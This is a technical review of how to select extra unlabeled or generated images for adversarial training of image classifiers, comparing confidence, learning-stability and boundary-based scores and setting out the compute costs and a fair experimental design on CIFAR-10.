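Ranking images by learning stability gives a similar order to ranking them by distance from the boundary. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* measures the smallest perturbation that changes a robust network's prediction and finds that it tends to be smaller for unstable images. Keeping stable images is therefore nearly the opposite of keeping boundary images, at least when both scores come from a robust network.

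The argument for keeping the confident, stable end of the ranking is that these images are more likely to belong to one of the classes and to have the right pseudo-label. An attack is also less likely to change them so much that the label no longer fits.

The argument for keeping images near the boundary is that easy images are redundant. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that the easiest CIFAR-10 images in each class look very similar, while the hardest are much more diverse. A network that already classifies an image correctly under attack learns little from another one like it. Attacks still succeed on images near the boundary, so each of these images has more effect on the classifier.

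### Why hard images become harder under attack

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear classifier to explain why an attack affects hard images more than easy ones. If an image lies at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary, its influence on the weights is roughly proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An attack that moves the image by $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary changes this factor to $1-\sigma(d-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor rises from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard image at $d=0.5$, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy image at $d=5$. Adversarial training therefore concentrates even more on the hard images.

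Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 8/255. Average error grew strongly with the budget on the 10,000 hardest images but hardly changed on the 10,000 easiest. At 8/255, the network began to fit the hard images after the learning rate dropped, and robust test accuracy started falling at the same time. Accuracy on the easy training images did not change, so the researchers conclude that the network was memorising the hard ones.

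Liu, Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers per class. They ranked the images by their average loss under attack over a whole training run. Adversarial training on a random 10,000 led to robust overfitting, but training on the easiest 10,000 did not. Adversarial training on the hardest 10,000 failed, though ordinary training on the same images still gave useful test accuracy.

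Hard images may still be useful despite these results. When Liu, Huang and colleagues started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones, the extra images helped as long as training stopped early. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images improved robustness but that the best cut-off is difficult to find. They therefore keep all the images and soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

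### Removing each end of a large generated pool

Both of those experiments used only labeled images. Maroto and Frossard (2024), in *PUMA*, tested both ends of the ranking with a million images generated by EDM. They trained a ResNet-18 using TRADES and ranked the images by the share of epochs in which an adversarially trained network misclassified them. That network misclassified the easiest 22% in fewer than 2% of epochs and the hardest 12% in every epoch. They measured robustness with the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack, which provides weaker evidence than AutoAttack.

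| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Easiest 22% and hardest 12% | 87.13% | 58.39% |

Removing the hardest images lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robustness. It had helped robustness during the first 100 to 150 epochs, but the advantage disappeared as the network trained on more new images. This fits the earlier results on small datasets, where removing hard images helped.

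Removing the easiest images raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by more than a point. It also increased the share of always-misclassified images in the pool from 12% to about 15%. Removing the misclassified images as well restored almost all the lost robustness, so they probably caused most of the loss.

Maroto and Frossard explain this with a simple model in which one linear classifier, the teacher, labels random 200-dimensional inputs and another, the student, learns from them. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) had used this kind of model to study ordinary training. In that setting, it is best to keep the hard examples when data is abundant and the easy ones when it is scarce. With abundant data, keeping the hard examples can make the error fall exponentially as the dataset grows, much faster than the usual power law.

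An attack can undo this advantage. In the teacher–student model, an attack with budget $\varepsilon=0.01$ can push any example within 0.01 of the teacher's boundary across it, which makes the example's label wrong. Only 0.8% of all examples are that close, but they all fall in the hardest tenth, so they make up 8% of the data if the student trains only on that tenth. Keeping only hard examples worked well at $\varepsilon=0.001$, but at $\varepsilon=0.01$ it did worse than keeping everything when data was abundant. Removing both the easiest examples and those within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary restored the exponential improvement.

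Nobody knows the true boundary for photographs, so PUMA estimates each image's distance to the boundary of an already trained robust network. It removes the images furthest from that boundary. For images closer to it than the attack budget, PUMA weakens the attack so that it stops at the estimated boundary. If the network misclassifies an image, PUMA perturbs it to lower the loss instead of raising it. The best version reached 91.37% clean accuracy, 3.5 points more than training on all the images with full-strength attacks, with practically the same robust accuracy (58.53%).

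Most of that gain came from the weaker attacks. In a comparable pair of runs, clean accuracy was 89.91% with no images removed and 90.65% with about a fifth removed. The method also worked poorly on a harder task with 100 ImageNet classes, where over 80% of the images were closer to the boundary than 8/255. Removing the easiest 10% of images there lowered robust accuracy from 13.05% to 7.22%.

### Finding boundary images by clustering

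Ghosh and colleagues keep boundary images but add random ones, because they found that too many boundary images cause overfitting. Their best method, LCS-KM, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images and use it to give every candidate a pseudo-label.
2. Run each candidate through this classifier and store the features from the second-to-last layer.
3. Group the features into $k$ clusters with k-means, which places the cluster centres to minimise the squared distances between images and their nearest centres.
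4. Rank the candidates by $d_2-d_1$, the gap between their distances to the second-nearest and the nearest centre, which is small for candidates between two clusters.
5. To select $m$ images, take the $\beta m$ candidates with the smallest differences and fill the remaining places at random from the rest of the pool.
6. Adversarially train the final network on the labeled and selected images.

With 500,000 candidates, $m$ = 100,000 and $\beta=0.4$, the selection contains 40,000 boundary images and 60,000 random ones. The method assumes that the clusters roughly match the classes. K-means doesn't use labels, so a gap between two clusters could separate two kinds of dog instead of two classes.

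The table shows the main CIFAR-10 results with a WRN-28-10, under AutoAttack with a budget of about 8/255. The web pool is the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues selected, and the generated pool has a million DDPM images. The times exclude image generation. Every epoch has 50,000 images regardless of the pool, so 100 epochs always take about 14.3 hours.

| Extra images | Web pool: robust accuracy | Web pool: hours | Generated pool: robust accuracy | Generated pool: hours |
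|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 10.7 | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| Random 20% | 54.2% | 14.3 | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| 20%, chosen by low confidence | 54.5% | 14.7 | 55.0% | 15.2 |
| 20%, chosen by clustering | 57.8% | 14.8 | 57.2% | 15.3 |
| All, stopped at epoch 100 | 57.6% | 14.3 | 55.9% | 14.3 |
| All, full training | 58.6% | 28.5 | 58.4% | 57.1 |

Both the confidence and the clustering selections include random images. Clustering beat a random selection of the same size by 3.6 points on the web pool and 3.0 on the generated pool, which is a large effect given that at least half the images in its selection were probably random too. Compared with full training on the whole pool, clustering lost 0.8 points on the web pool and took about half the time, and it lost 1.2 points on the generated pool and took about a quarter of the time.

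The comparison with full training makes selection look better than it is, because much of the saving comes from stopping early. Stopping the run on the whole web pool at epoch 100 took half an hour less than clustering and lost only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. On the generated pool, clustering beat early stopping by 1.3 points. Full training also improved to 59.8% and 59.9% when Ghosh and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually instead of in steps. The clustering selections are 2.0 and 2.7 points below these runs.

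On SVHN, clustering with a tenth of the extra images did nearly as well as using all of them. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, it reached 75.2% robust accuracy, compared with 73.0% for random selection and 75.3% for all 531,000 extra images. Clustering still beat random selection by 3.6 points under PGD when every image had its true label, so better pseudo-labels don't explain its advantage over random selection.

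In the chest X-ray experiment, clustering also beat random selection, with robust accuracy of 56% against 53% when each kept 10% of the unlabeled images. Using the full pool gave 58%. But only about 170 labeled images were left for testing, so the three-point difference between clustering and random selection is about five images.

### Generating boundary images directly

Selecting 200,000 images from a million generated ones wastes most of the generator's work. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fine-tune the generator to produce boundary images itself. They cluster the features of the labeled images and add the same distance difference to the generator's ordinary loss:

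$$L=L_{\text{DDPM}}+\lambda\,(d_2-d_1)$$

During fine-tuning, the program adds noise to a real image, removes some of it with one step of the generator, and computes $d_2-d_1$ for the result. Minimising this difference moves the output towards the space between clusters, while the first term of the loss keeps it realistic. About 10 to 20 epochs are usually enough. With more, the images become hard to recognise and less varied, and robust accuracy falls. The final set again mixes these boundary images with ordinary ones from the original generator.

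Training on 200,000 images made this way gave 57.4% robust accuracy, about the same as training on 200,000 selected from a million. The total time, including generation, was 15.7 hours instead of 19.1, compared with 61.0 hours for full training on all million images. Most of the time saved relative to full training therefore comes from training for 100 epochs instead of 400, but direct generation would save more with larger pools.

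### Making new versions of slowly learned images

In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) add synthetic variants of the harder images in ordinary (non-adversarial) training, while keeping the easy ones. After a few epochs, they divide the training images into two clusters by the network's outputs and select the cluster with the higher average loss, which contains about 30% of CIFAR-10 and 40% of CIFAR-100. They add noise to each selected image and use a diffusion model to remove it, which gives a similar but not identical image.

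Adding one new version of each slowly learned image gave higher clean accuracy than adding a new version of every image, and beat adding versions of a random subset of the same size. Across experiments on four standard datasets, the method improved accuracy by up to 2.8 points.

Repeating the original images worked less well than adding generated versions of them. The best result with repetition used each slowly learned image twice, and further copies did harm. With generated versions, the best result on CIFAR-10 used five times the original number of images. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a model in which every image consists of a useful feature and random noise. Five identical copies strengthen the feature but also repeat the same noise, which the network then memorises, whereas five different versions repeat only the feature. The new versions had to start from real images, because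 adding images generated from pure noise made the classifier worse than adding none.

Whether this works in adversarial training is an open question. Many images that are slow to learn under attack are ambiguous, and faithful new versions of them are ambiguous too. The result on repetition is still a useful warning about small selections of boundary images, since training repeats each image many times.

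### Why the results differ

Differences in how clean the pools were probably explain the largest part of the disagreement. Carmon and colleagues kept the 500,000 images with the most confident predictions, less than 1% of a corpus with few relevant images. Ghosh and colleagues looked for boundary images among those that Carmon and colleagues had kept, or in other pools with hardly any irrelevant images. The confidence rule can therefore be applied first and the boundary rule second. Starting with the boundary rule would be risky, because an irrelevant image can also lie between two clusters.

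The size of the pool matters too. Nieth and colleagues selected images with fluctuating predictions, which beat random selection when they kept 75% of CIFAR-10 or a class-balanced half of two million generated images. When they kept only half of CIFAR-10, this method scored 41.0%, against 44.9% for random selection. This agrees with the theory that hard images are more useful when data is abundant.

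Ghosh and colleagues found that the best share of boundary images is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the selection. If this held exactly, the best number of boundary images would be the same for every selection size, and any further images should be chosen at random.

A larger network can make better use of hard images. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* removed the least stable 20% of CIFAR-10 and trained Wide ResNets of increasing depth with a perturbation budget of 12/255. Removing these images improved robust accuracy less as the networks got deeper, and reduced it at WRN-34-10. Results from Ghosh and colleagues fit this pattern. With 20% of the web pool, clustering beat random selection by 3.2 points under PGD with a WRN-28-10, but by only 0.9 with the smaller ResNet-18.

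Higher capacity can also favor keeping more of the easy images, because a larger network needs more data. In Maroto and Frossard's experiments, a WRN-28 reached its best clean accuracy with fewer easy images removed than a ResNet-18 did. Using a large network is therefore a good reason to keep hard images, but only a weak reason to discard easy ones.

A larger perturbation budget favours keeping the stable end. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, the gain from removing unstable images grew with the budget. Liu, Huang and colleagues proved for a linear model that the disadvantage of training on hard examples also grows with the budget. Nieth and colleagues' results for half of CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Their selection did worse than random selection under the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack, but beat it by 2.7 points under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 128/255, which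 is easier to resist.

The last difference is the aim. Ghosh and colleagues try to match the robustness of training on the full pool with less computation, and a mixture of boundary and random images comes close. Their results suggest that the highest robustness comes from using the whole clean pool and training for longer. Removing unstable images has raised robust accuracy mainly for small networks trained without extra data, whereas large candidate pools are most useful for large networks trained with extra data.

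## Choosing between uncertainty and stability scores

Classifier confidence is the practical first choice for a large pool of unlabeled images because it needs no labels and takes one pass through an existing classifier. Computing learning stability for 500,000 candidates as thoroughly as its inventors did for CIFAR-10 would take about as much computation as 40 full adversarial training runs. Stability gives a more repeatable ranking and accounts for the attack, so it may be the better score for smaller pools whose labels come from a generator. This is an inference, because no published experiment appears to compare the two scores on extra data for adversarial training.

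### Two differences between the scores

Confidence comes from a finished network's prediction on a clean image. Learning stability uses predictions on attacked images from every epoch of training. A score can also use attacked images with only the finished network, or clean images across every epoch.

| | Finished network | Whole training run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | confidence, entropy, margin | forgetting events, mean confidence, average gradient norm |
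| Attacked images | whether the prediction survives an attack, smallest perturbation that changes it | learning stability |

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) measures the mean and standard deviation of confidence over the training run, and the share of predictions that are correct. This share is learning stability computed without the attack. Together, the mean and standard deviation separate examples that stay hard throughout training (low mean, low deviation) from ambiguous ones (high deviation), which a single stability score can't do.

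The average gradient norm comes from Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a run of $N$ epochs, it is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta_i,x,y)\big\|_2$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters after epoch $i$. A small $\ell_2$ perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the gradient norm, so this score contains some information about attacks even though it uses only clean images.

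Both differences seem to matter. *Selection via Proxy* (2019) compared forgetting events with entropy in ordinary training. A ResNet-164 trained on 30% of CIFAR-10 had a 7.7% error rate with images selected by forgetting events and 9.6% with images selected by entropy. On CIFAR-100, the error rates were 36.8% and 39.6%. With the largest subsets, the advantage of the whole-run score shrank to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points on CIFAR-100.

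In the pruning experiment of Nieth and colleagues, scores from attacked images worked better than scores from clean images, even when the clean-image scores came from an adversarially trained network. Making the scoring network robust may therefore help little unless the score also uses attacked images.

### How closely the rankings agree

On labeled images, the scores give broadly similar rankings. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Profiling for Adversarial Training*, the first version of the paper that introduced learning stability, compared it with three other measures on the CIFAR-10 training set. They took all of them from the same ten adversarial training runs and averaged the results for each image:

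- Predicted probability is the probability that the network from the best epoch gives to the true label of the clean image. Unstable images tend to have low probabilities.
- Smallest perturbation tends to be small for unstable images. It is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because the attack may miss an even smaller change.
- Learning order also agrees with stability, since the network tends to learn unstable images late.

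In a later paper on label noise, Dong and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by average predicted probability across several networks instead of by stability, then trained on the highest-ranked ones. Robust overfitting was weaker on the higher-quality subsets, as it was when they ranked by stability. The two scores seem nearly interchangeable for sorting a labeled dataset by quality.

This agreement may not carry over to a candidate pool, for three reasons. The probabilities in *Data Profiling for Adversarial Training* come from adversarially trained networks, but researchers selecting from a corpus used ordinary classifiers. The paper's networks had also been trained on the images they scored, and each of those images belonged to one of the ten classes.

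The third reason is that the probability of the true label isn't the same as confidence. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a dog and 5% of being a cat. The picture ranks near the bottom by the probability of its true label. A filter without access to the true label uses the 90%, so it ranks the picture near the top and labels it a dog. Confidence and stability therefore disagree most on confident mistakes, which are the most important images to filter out.

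Dong and colleagues suggest that methods based on predicted probability may work because they treat stable and unstable images differently. One example they mention is how Gowal and colleagues selected extra data. The correlation makes this explanation plausible, but Dong and colleagues didn't measure the stability of any extra image.

### Labels and unfamiliar images

Computing a stability score requires a label. For a generated image, the label can be the class requested from the generator. The score then partly reflects whether the image matches that class, because an image of a dog generated under "cat" should be hard to learn. For a web image with a pseudo-label, the score mostly measures whether a second network can learn the label assigned by the first.

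Some scores measure how stable a network's outputs are, without using labels. *Improving Performance of Semi-Supervised Learning by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) replaces the usual confidence threshold with an attack, and gives an image a pseudo-label only if the attack doesn't change the network's prediction. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures how much a network's outputs change under augmentations that preserve the class. It uses this score to choose which training images to attack, but the score could also rank unlabeled candidates.

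The attack test needs an adversarially trained network or a much smaller budget. With an ordinary classifier at the usual budget, nearly every candidate would fail, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Neither confidence nor stability reliably rejects images from outside the task's classes, but they probably fail in different ways. A single teapot labeled "truck" can get high confidence but should be hard to learn. If thousands of teapots have that label, the network can learn the pattern. Stability should therefore reject isolated irrelevant images better than large groups of them.

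Both scores need a separate check for relevance. *LiBaGS* (2026), a method for selecting generated images near the decision boundary, adds a score for how well real data support a candidate. It rejects most candidates that have high uncertainty but lie far from the real images.

Another remedy is to train the network to be uncertain about irrelevant images. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses ImageNet as extra data for CIFAR-10 and treats images above a confidence threshold as related to the task. For the rest, the training target is the average of random labels, which gives every class the same probability. Training on these less related images makes confidence better at separating related images from unrelated ones. The eleventh class in Carmon and colleagues' classifier has a similar purpose.

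### Repeatability and fine distinctions

A good score should rank images similarly across training runs with different random seeds or networks. All four measures that Dong and colleagues tested did this, and they chose stability mainly because it was the most consistent. The 10,000 least stable images were largely the same across ten runs with different seeds.

Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging. Stability combines 160 predictions per run, while predicted probability and smallest perturbation come from a single epoch. Averaging confidence over several epochs or classifiers might make it about as repeatable. Training five ordinary classifiers takes far less computation than one adversarial training run on the pool. The classifiers should be fully trained, because *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* warns that uncertainty estimates can be unreliable early in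 training.

Repeatability doesn't make a ranking correct, because networks that train on the same wrong labels can repeat the same mistakes.

Stability also separates images less finely than confidence. One run of 160 epochs can produce only 161 different values. Dong and colleagues got about 1,600 values from ten runs on 50,000 images, or roughly 31 images per value. When they split the dataset into ten groups of 5,000, ties affected only about 0.6% of the images between neighbouring groups. With the same number of values, 500,000 candidates would average about 310 images per value, a negligible number when choosing the best 100,000. Real ties are less evenly spread, because a network classifies many easy images correctly in almost every epoch.

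Counting correct predictions gives scores that are too coarse in short runs. After 20 epochs, an average of about 24,000 candidates would share each possible score. Instead, recording the average probability that the model assigns to the label under attack can avoid most ties and requires no extra passes.

Confidence scores are almost never exactly tied, but small differences between them may mean little. An overconfident classifier can assign 99.98% confidence to one image and 99.99% to another, and this difference is weak evidence that the second is a better training image.

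### The cost for 500,000 candidates

Robust self-training already runs an ordinary classifier over every candidate to assign pseudo-labels. The same pass gives the confidence, so this score requires almost no extra computation. Computing it separately would take only 500,000 forward passes.

Learning stability requires adversarial training on the pool, which takes eleven forward-and-backward passes per image in each epoch with a ten-step attack. Ten runs of 160 epochs therefore take

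$$11\times160\times10=17{,}600$$

passes per candidate, or 8.8 billion for the whole pool. A forward-and-backward pass takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, so the full procedure costs over 50,000 times as much as confidence.

| Score | Passes per candidate | Total for 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1, forward only | 0.5 million |
| Change under ten augmentations | 11, forward only | 5.5 million |
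| Survival of one ten-step attack | about 10 | 5 million |
| Stability, one run of 25 epochs | 275 | 140 million |
| Average gradient norm, one ordinary run of 160 epochs | 320 | 160 million |
| Stability, one run of 160 epochs | 1,760 | 880 million |
| Stability, three runs of 160 epochs | 5,280 | 2.6 billion |
| Stability, ten runs of 160 epochs | 17,600 | 8.8 billion |

The figures exclude the labeled images and the training of any network needed beforehand. For comparison, Gowal and colleagues' main training run with 500,000 extra images took about 220 million passes in total.

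One 160-epoch run on CIFAR-10 took Dong and colleagues about 15 hours with a ResNet-18 on a single GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. At that speed, ten runs on a pool ten times as large would take two months, while computing confidence with the same network would take about two minutes.

Using one run instead of ten saves 90% of the computation and is probably enough for a rough cut-off, because different runs identify mostly the same unstable images. But one 160-epoch run takes four times as much computation as the training run it is supposed to improve. The run could still be worthwhile for a widely used pool, such as the 500,000 images of Carmon and colleagues, if someone published the ranking for others to reuse.

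Training smaller networks for fewer epochs could save more time. In *Selection via Proxy*, counting forgetting events took 218 minutes with a ResNet-164 trained for 181 epochs, but 4 minutes with a ResNet-20 trained for 25. The images selected using the ResNet-20 were just as good, with a final error of 7.3% when training on 30% of CIFAR-10, compared with 7.7% using the ResNet-164. This was ordinary training, and a small network may be less useful for predicting which images a large one can learn under attack.

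Ghosh and colleagues considered ranking candidates by how much their predictions change under a PGD attack, but decided this would take too much computation for large pools. Their running times suggest that the attack itself is manageable. In their setup, 100 epochs of adversarial training took 14.3 hours, which works out to about 1.3 hours for attacking 500,000 images once. Getting a robust network to attack takes longer, since adversarial training on the labeled images alone took 10.7 hours. Their objection therefore applies mainly to people who don't already have a robust network.

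### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

The experiments in *Data Profiling for Adversarial Training* use only CIFAR-10, with no extra data. The paper concludes that researchers should choose high-quality extra data more carefully, but it doesn't test stability as a way to choose it. Xiong and colleagues, who reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness in 2023, list the effect of unlabeled-sample quality as an open question. Their example is a picture with both a cat and a dog in a task that requires choosing one. They also call for methods that prioritise particular unlabeled samples. Ghosh and colleagues have since compared confidence with clustering, but not with a score computed from the training history.

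The closest comparison on extra data is between results from two papers. Nieth and colleagues selected a million generated images by a predicted training-history score, while Wang and colleagues selected a million by classifier confidence. The first selection gave 0.21 points more robust accuracy. That difference is too small to favor either score, especially since one group kept half of its pool and the other kept a fifth. Nieth and colleagues kept the images with the most variable predictions, so they weren't selecting for stability.

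Du and colleagues tested both kinds of score on real and synthetic images, but in ordinary rather than adversarial training. One of their methods keeps every image and gives it the weight $1/(1+\log(1+s))$, where $s$ is the number of forgetting events. An image with ten forgetting events therefore has about 29% of the weight of an image with none. Reweighting like this avoids a hard cut-off, which is useful when the score is imprecise.

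Ramesh and colleagues tested a whole-run score in adversarial training, but only on labeled data. They kept the images with the lowest average gradient norm, trained a ResNet-18 on them using TRADES, and compared the results with those from random subsets of the same size. The table shows robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Share of dataset kept | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, low gradient norm | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, low gradient norm |
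|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.83% | 28.41% | 7.04% | 11.94% |
| 20% | 36.27% | 38.71% | 14.05% | 19.90% |
| 40% | 42.46% | 44.50% | 19.15% | 23.52% |
| 60% | 46.27% | 48.01% | 22.40% | 25.53% |

The differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was mostly below half a point. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method beat random selection when it kept 5% or 20% of the images, but was 1.1 points worse at 40%. These results show that a score from clean images can help adversarial training when data is scarce. They are weaker evidence about large pools, where easy images are more likely to be redundant.

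### A fair comparison

A good model for the experiment is *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026), which compares filters for synthetic images in ordinary training. It applies every filter to the same pools from three generators, removes the same share of images each time, and includes runs with no synthetic data and with all of it. For adversarial training, a fair test of confidence against stability could go as follows:

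1. Take one pool that someone has already filtered for relevance, and give each image a fixed label that every method has to use. The extra SVHN images are a good choice because their hidden true labels can show whether a score works by removing wrong pseudo-labels.
2. Score every image by ordinary confidence and by learning stability. Adding mean confidence over an ordinary run and survival of an attack on a robust network would show whether the training history or the attack makes the difference.
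3. Keep the same number of images per class for every score. Test both ends of each ranking, since the best end may differ between scores.
4. Include several random selections with the same size and class balance, along with the full pool and no extra data.
5. Train the same network for the same number of steps on each selection, and measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack.
6. Repeat the comparison with equal total computation, so that the confidence selection gets a longer training run in place of the passes spent on computing stability.

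AutoAttack is essential for comparing the two scores because they will select different shares of ambiguous images. Dong and colleagues added unstable images to a stable subset of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the added images came from "airplane" and "ship", two classes that look similar, PGD overestimated robustness by much more than it had without them. Unstable images from "airplane" and "horse" did not have this effect, and neither did stable images from "airplane" and "ship". A PGD test could therefore give an unfair advantage to whichever score keeps more ambiguous images.

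The experiment also needs enough repeated runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.25 points, a difference of 0.4 points needs about four runs per selection to exceed two standard errors, and a difference of 0.2 needs about thirteen.

### Which score for which situation

The table gives the best-supported choice for some common situations. An entry marked "inference" has no direct test in adversarial training with extra data.

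| Situation | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web corpus | Confidence plus a relevance filter | Tested: such selections raised robust accuracy, though not in comparison with stability |
| Clean pool, little computing time | Clustering to find boundary images, mixed with random ones | Tested by Ghosh and colleagues against confidence and random selection |
| Labeled dataset, small network, no extra data | Learning stability or average gradient norm | Tested, with small gains or large ones depending on the size of the subset |
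| Small generated pool with doubtful class labels | Stability from one run | Inference: wrong labels should be hard to learn if they have no pattern |
| Few human labels, so many wrong pseudo-labels | Agreement among several ordinary classifiers | Inference: stability would depend on the same unreliable labels |
| A robust network already exists | Smallest perturbation that changes the prediction | Inference: it correlates with stability and needs no training on the pool |

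To use stability on a large pool, one could first filter the images by confidence and relevance, then compute stability only for those that remain. For 100,000 images, a 25-epoch run takes 27.5 million passes, an eighth of the computation in Gowal and colleagues' training run. It is unknown whether filtering by stability would raise robust accuracy enough to justify even this much computation.

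## Training on the selected data and testing whether selection helped

Choices made after selecting the data can change robust accuracy more than the selection does. On CIFAR-10, a better mix of labeled and extra images in each batch raised robust accuracy by about one point, while doubling an already long training run lowered it by 1.4 points. Replacing a weak test attack with a strong one lowered one method's score by 27 points. Good selections often differ by less than a point, so a fair test keeps these choices fixed, includes a random selection of the same size as a baseline, and uses a strong attack.

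### How much each extra image counts

The mix of images in each batch determines the weight of every extra image. If extra images fill a share $g$ of each batch, one extra image counts, relative to one labeled image,

$$w=\frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{\text{number of labeled images}}{\text{number of extra images}}$$

Carmon and colleagues made each CIFAR-10 batch half labeled images and half extra images, which gives $w=0.1$. On SVHN, they drew every batch from a single pool of labeled and extra images because all the extra images show digits, which gives $w=1$.

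In their 2020 paper, Gowal and colleagues tested other ratios of labeled to extra images, using the same 500,000 extra images. A ratio of 3:7 worked best, giving 0.95 points more robust accuracy than 1:1. Increasing the share of labeled images gradually lowered robust accuracy until it was no better than without extra data. Wang and colleagues also found 3:7 best with one million generated images, but 2:8 was consistently better with five million.

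| Extra images | Labeled : extra in each batch | Weight of one extra image |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1:1 | 0.10 |
| 500,000 | 3:7 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 1:1 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 3:7 | 1.17 |
| 1 million | 3:7 | 0.12 |
| 5 million | 2:8 | 0.04 |

A smaller selection gives each image more weight, and comparing it with a random selection of the same size controls for this effect. The best mix may still differ between selections, so an experimenter who tunes it only for the new method could gain most of a point from the tuning alone. A ratio of 3:7 is a reasonable start for a clean pool. A noisier pool probably needs more labeled images, as the theory for generated data also suggests.

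### Training length, network size and checkpoints

Models need longer training to benefit fully from extra data. The table gives robust accuracies from Gowal and colleagues, where an epoch means 50,000 images, whether original or extra.

| Epochs | No extra data | 500,000 extra images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% | 6.6 points |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% | 8.3 points |
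| 800 | not reported | 56.98% | – |

The same pool appears to add three points after 100 epochs and eight after 400. A short run can therefore make a small selection look better than the full pool. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, selection by clustering did better than the full pool at epoch 100 but worse after full training.

A comparison of selections should match both the number of updates and the batch size, because runs with equal epochs but different batch sizes make different numbers of updates. In Gowal and colleagues' standard set-up, batches contain 128 images without extra data and 1,024 with it, so the runs without extra data make eight times as many updates per epoch.

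The learning-rate schedule also changes the apparent benefit of extra data. Gowal and colleagues measured a gain of 7.6 points when they cut the learning rate in steps and 10.4 points when they lowered it along a cosine curve. The gain was larger with the cosine schedule because the run without extra data scored 3.3 points lower, not because the extra data was more useful.

A larger network can improve results more than a better selection. With their own 500,000 extra images, Gowal and colleagues reached 62.8% with a WRN-28-10 and 65.9% with a WRN-70-16. Every selection in a comparison should therefore be tested with the same network. The comparison is worth repeating with a second network because the effect of a selection can reverse. Removing unstable images, for example, helped small networks and hurt a large one. The advantage of Gowal and colleagues' images over those of Carmon and colleagues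 held on both networks, at 0.7 points with the WRN-28-10 and 0.8 with the WRN-70-16.

The choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the network that the experimenter tests) matters most for runs that overfit. Carmon and colleagues' gain from extra data could range from 7 to 15 points, depending on the settings and checkpoint of the run without extra data. They reported the 7-point gain, which is the fairest choice.

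Averaging the network's parameters makes the result depend less on the exact epoch. After each update, the training program computes

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

and the experimenter tests $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$. Gowal and colleagues found that the averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs. Averaging added 1.4 points without extra data and 0.7 with it, so using it in only one of two runs would distort the comparison.

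### The runs to compare

Of the three controls, only the random selection, with the same size and class balance, shows whether the score itself is useful. Training on the whole pool shows whether discarding images helped at all, and training on the labeled set alone shows whether the extra data helped.

Comparing only with the labeled set would make almost any selection score look good. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, adding a random fifth of the web pool gained five points over using no extra data. Each run of the random control should draw a new subset, so that the variation between runs includes the effect of which examples were drawn.

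The experimenter should choose the cut-off, the batch mix and the checkpoint using validation images that are in neither the training nor the test set. If someone tries six equally good cut-offs and reports the best test result, variation between runs alone adds about 0.3 points to that result. Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use 1,024 validation images, which is too few to choose between similar cut-offs. With that many images, two classifiers that disagree on 8% of them can easily differ by 0.9 points by chance. With 5,000 images, that difference falls to 0.4 points.

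Results should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, because there are easier ways to trade one for the other than selecting data. With the 500,000 extra images, Gowal and colleagues gained 1.0 point of robust accuracy but lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy when they switched from plain adversarial training to TRADES. Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5. If a selection method raises robust accuracy with a similar loss of clean accuracy, it has not clearly improved the data.

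### Judging a half-point gain

Suppose a classifier trained on selected images has 58.9% robust accuracy and one trained on randomly chosen ones has 58.4%. The difference is 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which could be due to the choice of test images or to the random seeds of the two runs.

Both classifiers are tested on the same images, so only the images on which they disagree contribute to the difference in accuracy. Suppose there are 800 of these, and the first classifier is right on 425 and the second on 375. If each disagreement were decided by a fair coin toss, the difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{800}\approx28$ images, or 0.28 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images.

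If we treat the 0.25-point spread between Gowal and colleagues' repeated runs as the standard deviation of one run across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $0.25\times\sqrt2\approx0.35$ points.

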